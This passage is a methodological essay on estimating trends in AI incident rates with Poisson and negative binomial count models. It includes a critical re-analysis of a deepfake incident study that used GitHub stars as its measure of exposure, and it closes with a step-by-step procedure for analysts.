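The simplest version treats each month's count as a random draw from a Poisson distribution with an expected value μ:

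log μ(t) = log E(t) + a

The term log E(t) is the offset. Boshuizen and Feskens (2010), in *Fitting additive Poisson models*, derive it from the definition of a rate as cases divided by exposure, which fixes its coefficient at one. The model can include months without incidents because it takes the logarithm of the expected count, not the observed count.

The analyst then adds a time trend and a term for reporting:

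log μ(t) = log E(t) + a + b × t + c × R(t)

R(t) could be 0 before a reporting law and 1 afterwards, or it could be an index of press attention.

| Coefficient | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a | Log of recorded incidents per unit of use at the start, with R at zero | −3 means 0.05 incidents per unit |
| b | Monthly growth in risk per use, plus any growth in reporting that R misses | 0.02 means 27% a year |
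| c | Change in the log of the recorded share when R rises by one | 1.61 means a fivefold rise |

People usually want to know the trend b, but it measures risk alone only if R captures every lasting change in reporting. For example, if R leaves out a database's slow expansion into new languages, that expansion will look like growing risk.

*Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?* uses a model of this kind for European reports of side effects, with an offset for the population at risk and a step when the monitoring status changed. The researchers chose the step in advance and also looked for a gradual change. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) explain in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* that an analyst who picks the shape of the change by trying several and keeping the best fit is more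 likely to mistake a random fluctuation for an effect.

A step term also includes the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. If a reporting law took effect in the month that a risky product came out, c would combine both effects. Lopez Bernal and colleagues suggest adding a control outcome that the change could not have affected. For an AI reporting law, that could be a type of harm that the same database records but the law doesn't cover.

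### More scatter than Poisson allows

In a Poisson distribution, the variance equals the mean. Incident counts often vary more than that because one event sets off others, or because a burst of publicity brings in a batch of reports. In a Poisson model of such counts, the estimated coefficients may still be about right, but their standard errors will be too small, so chance movements will look significant.

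The negative binomial model handles this by multiplying each month's expected count by a random factor. *Stationarity and ergodic properties for some observation-driven models in random environments* (2020) describes the distribution as a mixture of Poisson distributions whose means follow a gamma distribution. The variance becomes

variance = μ + k × μ²

With an expected count of 10 and k = 0.5, the variance is 60 instead of 10, so a typical month's count differs from the average by about 8 instead of 3.

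The correction for overdispersion can be large. *Can dual active ingredient Interceptor® G2 insecticide-treated net (ITN) replace indoor residual spraying (IRS) efficiently?*, a study of malaria in Côte d'Ivoire, first fitted a Poisson model with population as the offset. The estimated dispersion was 86.7, so the standard errors should have been about nine times as large. A negative binomial model reduced the dispersion ratio to roughly one.

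Very sparse counts can make the best-fitting value of c infinite. This happens when every month before a law has zero incidents and some months after it have at least one. *Solutions to problems of nonexistence of parameter estimates and sparse data bias* covers several remedies, including a Bayesian model with a weak prior that rules out absurdly large effects. An analyst could also combine rare categories, but would then be answering a vaguer question.

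### Freeing the coefficient on use

The offset assumes that incidents rise in proportion to use unless risk or reporting changes. To test this, the analyst enters log E as an ordinary variable and lets the data choose its coefficient, d:

log μ(t) = d × log E(t) + a + b × t + c × R(t)

If d is close to one and its margin of error is small, the data support the view that recorded incidents rise in proportion to use. If d is 0.6, recorded incidents rise by only about 52% when use doubles.

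The test works only if use has risen unevenly, because otherwise a free coefficient can absorb a steady rise in risk, as it can in a cointegration regression. If log use grows by 0.05 a month, d = 1 and b = 0.02 predict the same counts as d = 1.4 and b = 0. Over a few years, real use can come close enough to this steady growth to make both estimates nearly useless. In that case it is better to keep the offset and state that proportionality is an assumption.

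### Errors that wander

These count models also assume that monthly counts are independent of each other after adjusting for use, trend and reporting. If risk per use or the reporting rate has a stochastic trend that no term in the model captures, the errors will have one too. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes this as the mark of a spurious regression between unrelated random walks, and using a count model does not prevent it.

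A rough calculation shows how serious this can be. Suppose a database records about 10 incidents a month for four years, and the true rate moves up or down at random by about 10% a month with no tendency to rise. A Poisson model would give the trend b a standard error of about 0.003, but the random changes in the rate alone would typically move the estimate about 0.016 away from zero. The estimated trend would be statistically significant, up or down, in roughly two-thirds of such histories. The usual correction for extra scatter would barely help, because it would raise the standard error by only about 15%.

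The analyst therefore needs the same checks as for other time series. Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend plotting the residuals and their partial autocorrelations, which measure how strongly each month's residual depends on earlier ones. If the dependence fades within a few months, adjusted standard errors can account for it. *The impact of COVID-19 pandemic on reported tuberculosis incidence and mortality* proposes them for autocorrelation that remains after adjusting for season. The analyst can also use a count autoregression, in which this month's expected count depends partly on last month's. If the residuals drift away from zero without returning, neither method is enough, and the analyst should go back to the fixed-slope test of the log rate.

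### Deepfakes, GitHub stars and web searches

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham and colleagues applied a model with all these parts to 296 deepfake incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering March 2017 to September 2025. Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so they based their exposure measure on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users can give a project a star to bookmark it or show approval. Abraham and colleagues added up the stars of eight projects for swapping faces or cloning voices, and halved each star's weight every 24 months to account for tools going out of date.

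They measured attention with Google Trends' monthly index of searches for "deepfake". Their negative binomial model used the log of ageing stars as the offset and included the search index and a trend that could curve. A rise of one standard deviation in searches, about 24 points on a 100-point scale, was associated with 88% more incidents. The margin of error runs from about 15% fewer incidents to four times as many, so the data give little evidence on whether attention mattered.

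Abraham and colleagues then took the difference between the log of each month's count and the log of the count the model predicted, and called it excess risk. They used an algorithm named PELT to divide this series into stretches with different averages, with a penalty for each extra break. The main break was in March 2022, and the average stayed higher for the remaining 43 months. They conclude that the underlying risk shifted about a year before raw counts surged in 2023.

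### Does the break survive the checks?

Abraham and colleagues varied several settings, and the later years always had a higher average than the earlier ones. The date of the increase was less stable. The main break fell in February 2022 with half-lives of 6 or 12 months. In the same checks, it fell in September 2021 with a half-life of 24 months, although the main analysis also used 24 months. A lower penalty for breaks moved the increase to January 2023 and divided the series into five periods.

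| Period | Incidents a month | Average excess risk (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 – June 2020 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| July 2020 – September 2021 | 0.3 | −1.01 |
| October 2021 – December 2022 | 0.7 | −0.05 |
| January 2023 – January 2025 | 6.7 | +0.69 |
| February – September 2025 | 13.2 | +0.05 |

In this finer division, excess risk in 2022 was no higher than in 2017–2020. The higher penalty merges most of 2022 with the much busier period that followed, so the rise seems to begin earlier. Only about ten incidents occurred from October 2021 to December 2022, too few to date a change to a particular month.

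Another check grouped months by their level and recent direction, ignoring their dates. It put 30 of the 43 months after March 2022 in high-risk groups, along with 22 of the 60 earlier months. The level was higher on average in the later period, but it was not high throughout, and it had also been high in some earlier months.

The early values are fragile because they depend on which number replaces zero. At 0.2 to 0.3 incidents a month, roughly three-quarters of the months had none. The count model can handle zeros, but the excess-risk formula takes a logarithm, which is undefined at zero, so a small number has to be used instead. With an expected count of 0.3, replacing zero with 0.5 puts the month well above expectation, while replacing it with 0.1 puts it far below.

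This fragility also affects the paper's tests of policies, which compare the three months before a measure with the three months after. Excess risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations around a change in TikTok's rules in August 2020, and Abraham and colleagues read this as evidence that the rules worked. But each three-month window would contain only about one incident.

The model fitted the data best with a dispersion of k = 0.5, but Abraham and colleagues used 1.5 because lower values left the residuals too smooth for PELT to work on. They report that the general pattern held for values from 0.5 to 2. Even so, they chose a worse-fitting model because it left more structure to detect, which weakens the evidence that the structure is real.

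### What the adjusted series leaves out

The larger problem is that the model's expected count already includes a rising curve. Subtracting that count to get "excess risk" therefore removes the steady growth in incidents per unit of exposure, along with the effects of use and attention. The result shows whether a month was above or below the curve.

The last row of the table shows that excess risk in 2025 was close to its long-run average, although incidents were at their highest. The signal was near zero only because the fitted curve had risen too. Abraham and colleagues take the result to mean that incidents per unit of tool availability had returned to their baseline, though they leave open whether risk had really normalised. But incidents were more than 50 times as frequent as in the first period, while the exposure index could have grown at most tenfold because they scaled it to run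 from 10 to 100, so incidents per unit of exposure had risen at least fivefold.

The curve is the better place to look for growing risk. If time is in years, as the size of the coefficients implies, the fitted rate rose about 5.5-fold between mid-2021 and September 2025 with attention held constant. Most of this rise comes from the curvature, which just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

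The scaling makes even that figure doubtful, because forcing exposure into a range from 10 to 100 changes how fast it grows, whereas multiplying it by a constant would change only the intercept. If ageing stars increased 100-fold, the scaled index would increase only tenfold, and the missing growth would appear as a tenfold rise in the rate.

### Stars, downloads and release dates

An offset should also measure use, but a GitHub star is at best a sign of interest. People can star a project they never run, and someone can make thousands of deepfakes without starring anything. Many people also make deepfakes with apps and websites whose use GitHub doesn't record.

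Software research gives some support for using stars as a rough guide to use. *On the Popularity of GitHub Applications* (2015) found that stars tend to correlate with how much other programs use a project. But *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) cites later studies that found only a moderate correlation with actual use. It also identified 6 million suspected fake stars given between July 2019 and December 2024. These surged in 2024, and AI projects were among the common recipients. If any of the eight deepfake projects bought stars, measured exposure would be too high and the incident rate too low.

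Downloads would probably be a better measure of use than stars. *Evolving Collaboration, Dependencies, and Use in the Rust Open Source Software Ecosystem* (2022) treats downloads as the more technical measure of use and stars as closer to visibility, because a background library can have many downloads and few stars. *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018) reports that projects tend to gain more stars right after their public release. If use builds up later, exposure measured by stars will be too high at first and too low afterwards, and the estimated risk will rise even if the harm per use stays the same.

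Abraham and colleagues link the March 2022 break to the mainstream release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. Both tools appeared more than a year after the supposed break, so they can't explain it. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates Roop's GitHub project to 28 May 2023 and FaceFusion to 17 August 2023. *Generating and Detecting Various Types of Fake Image and Audio Content* (2025) lists release dates of 25 June and 20 August 2023. The releases fit the surge in raw counts better, although in the five-period division that surge had already begun by January 2023.

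The deepfake model is therefore weak evidence about risk per use. Recorded incidents clearly grew, probably faster than GitHub stars, but the model can't show when the change happened or separate it from growth in use that the stars don't measure.

### When incidents cause the attention

Adding an attention index to a model is meant to correct for incidents that entered the database only because journalists were looking for them. But incidents also attract attention. Abraham and colleagues mention the Taylor Swift deepfakes of January 2024 as a case that could multiply worldwide interest. If searches rise because harm rises, adjusting for searches removes part of the rise in harm from the estimate.

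In both invented cases below, use stays constant, and recorded incidents and searches both quadruple.

| | Harm drives attention | Attention drives reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Harms a month | 10 → 40 | 40 → 40 |
| Share recorded | 50% → 50% | 12.5% → 50% |
| Entries a month | 5 → 20 | 5 → 20 |
| Search index | 25 → 100 | 25 → 100 |

A model that adjusts for searches would attribute the whole increase to attention in both cases. This is correct in the second case but wrong in the first, where risk per use quadrupled. No statistical test on these figures could distinguish the two cases, because the figures are identical.

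Choosing months to study by how much attention they received can cause a related error. *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* derives the size of this error for Poisson models. Suppose an analyst studies only months in which deepfakes made headlines, and both new tools and incidents make headlines more likely. The estimated effect of new tools on incidents then shifts by exactly the strength of their interaction in producing headlines, measured on the log-additive scale, so there is no bias if they don't interact on that scale.

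Using last month's searches to predict this month's incidents helps a little, but interest in a scandal can last for months, and the earlier searches may have followed earlier incidents. Changes in attention unrelated to harm, such as those caused by a popular film about deepfakes, are safer to use. The best option is to estimate the reporting rate from an independent list of harms, as in capture–recapture, which avoids using attention as a proxy. If neither is possible, the analyst can report the trend with and without the attention term. When attention both follows harm and increases reporting, the true trend will often lie between the two.

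### Two rates with the same denominator

Analysts sometimes divide the attention measure by use, as they do incidents, to make the two comparable. Because the two ratios share a denominator, they can rise and fall together even if incidents and attention are unrelated. The statistician Karl Pearson described this effect in 1897, and the biostatistician Richard Kronmal warned about it in 1993.

Suppose that the logarithms of incidents N, news stories A and use E all vary independently, with variances v(N), v(A) and v(E). The correlation between log N − log E and log A − log E is

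v(E) / √[(v(N) + v(E)) × (v(A) + v(E))]

Dividing two unrelated counts by use can make them look correlated, because a month of unusually high use lowers both ratios and a month of low use raises both. If the logs of incidents, news stories and use vary independently with equal variance, the correlation between the logs of incidents per user and news stories per user is 0.5. If log use has nine times the variance of each of the other two, the correlation is 0.9. Someone who saw this correlation might wrongly conclude that the press drives reporting.

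A similar effect appears if an analyst compares incidents per user with the number of users. If incidents and use have equal variances and are unrelated, the correlation is about −0.7, which could be mistaken for evidence that AI becomes safer as more people use it.

Kronmal recommended including the denominator in the model as a separate variable instead of dividing by it. The count model with a free coefficient on use does this. A model with an offset also avoids the first trap as long as attention is not divided by use. The deepfake study meets this condition. But neither model corrects errors in the measure of use, which carry over directly into the estimated rate.

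### How far reporting would have to fall

When the reporting rate is unknown, the analyst can still ask how much it would have to change to overturn the conclusion. From the formula N = E × λ × p,

change in λ = change in N / (change in E × change in p)

where each change is a ratio of the later year to the earlier one. The AI Incident Database's count rose 1.55-fold from 2024 to 2025. If AI use tripled over the same year, which is an assumption, recorded incidents per use fell to 1.55 / 3 = 0.52 of their former level. Risk per use was then flat or rising only if the reporting rate fell by 48% or more.

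The table gives the change in risk per use under other assumptions.

| Growth in use | Reporting rate halves | Reporting rate unchanged | Reporting rate rises by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 1.2 | × 2.58 | × 1.29 | × 0.86 |
| × 2 | × 1.55 | × 0.78 | × 0.52 |
| × 3 | × 1.03 | × 0.52 | × 0.34 |
| × 5 | × 0.62 | × 0.31 | × 0.21 |

A 48% fall in one year would be large, especially while press attention was growing, but it can't be ruled out because there are few editors and they record repeated failures as a single entry.

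The estimate of use also needs a margin of error. Suppose, as Mengesha and colleagues do for chatbot conversations, that each year's figure is within a factor of 1.5 of the truth with 95% confidence, and that the errors in the two years are independent. An estimated threefold rise in use would then have a 95% range of 1.7-fold to 5.3-fold. Including chance variation in the counts, recorded incidents per use would be between 0.28 and 0.94 of their former level, so reporting would have to have fallen by between 6% and 72% for risk to have stayed flat. If the same method produced both figures for use, some errors would cancel and these ranges would be narrower.

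### A procedure for an analyst

An analyst who sees the trend before choosing a measure of use may be tempted to pick the one that gives the more striking result.

1. Define the harm, the unit of use, the population and the period, and decide whether the question concerns total harm or risk per use.
2. Count incidents by the date they happened. Merge duplicates, apply one definition throughout, and correct recent months for late reports.
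3. Choose the main measure of use and at least one alternative before comparing either with the incidents. Check that each has a true zero and that nobody has rescaled its growth.
4. List the dates on which laws, search methods or editorial rules changed, and decide whether each should enter the model as a step or as a gradual change.
5. Plot incidents, use and incidents per use on a logarithmic scale. Split them by product or type of use if the mix has shifted.
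6. Fit the Poisson model with log use as the offset and a time trend. Switch to the negative binomial if the counts vary more than Poisson allows.
7. Add the reporting terms. Show the trend with and without any measure of attention that incidents could have caused.
8. Free the coefficient on use. If its margin of error is wide, keep the offset and state the assumption.
9. Check the residuals for persistence. If they wander, apply the time-series tests to the log rate and don't rely on the model's standard errors.
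10. Check any proposed cause against its date, and repeat the analysis with the alternative measure of use and different starting months.
11. Calculate how far the reporting rate would have to change to reverse the result, and look for an independent list of harms that could show whether it did.
12. Give the trend with its full range. If plausible values for use or reporting allow risk per use to have either risen or fallen, report the direction as unknown. Mengesha and colleagues also treat a change of less than about 5% as flat, which prevents a tiny difference from deciding the answer.
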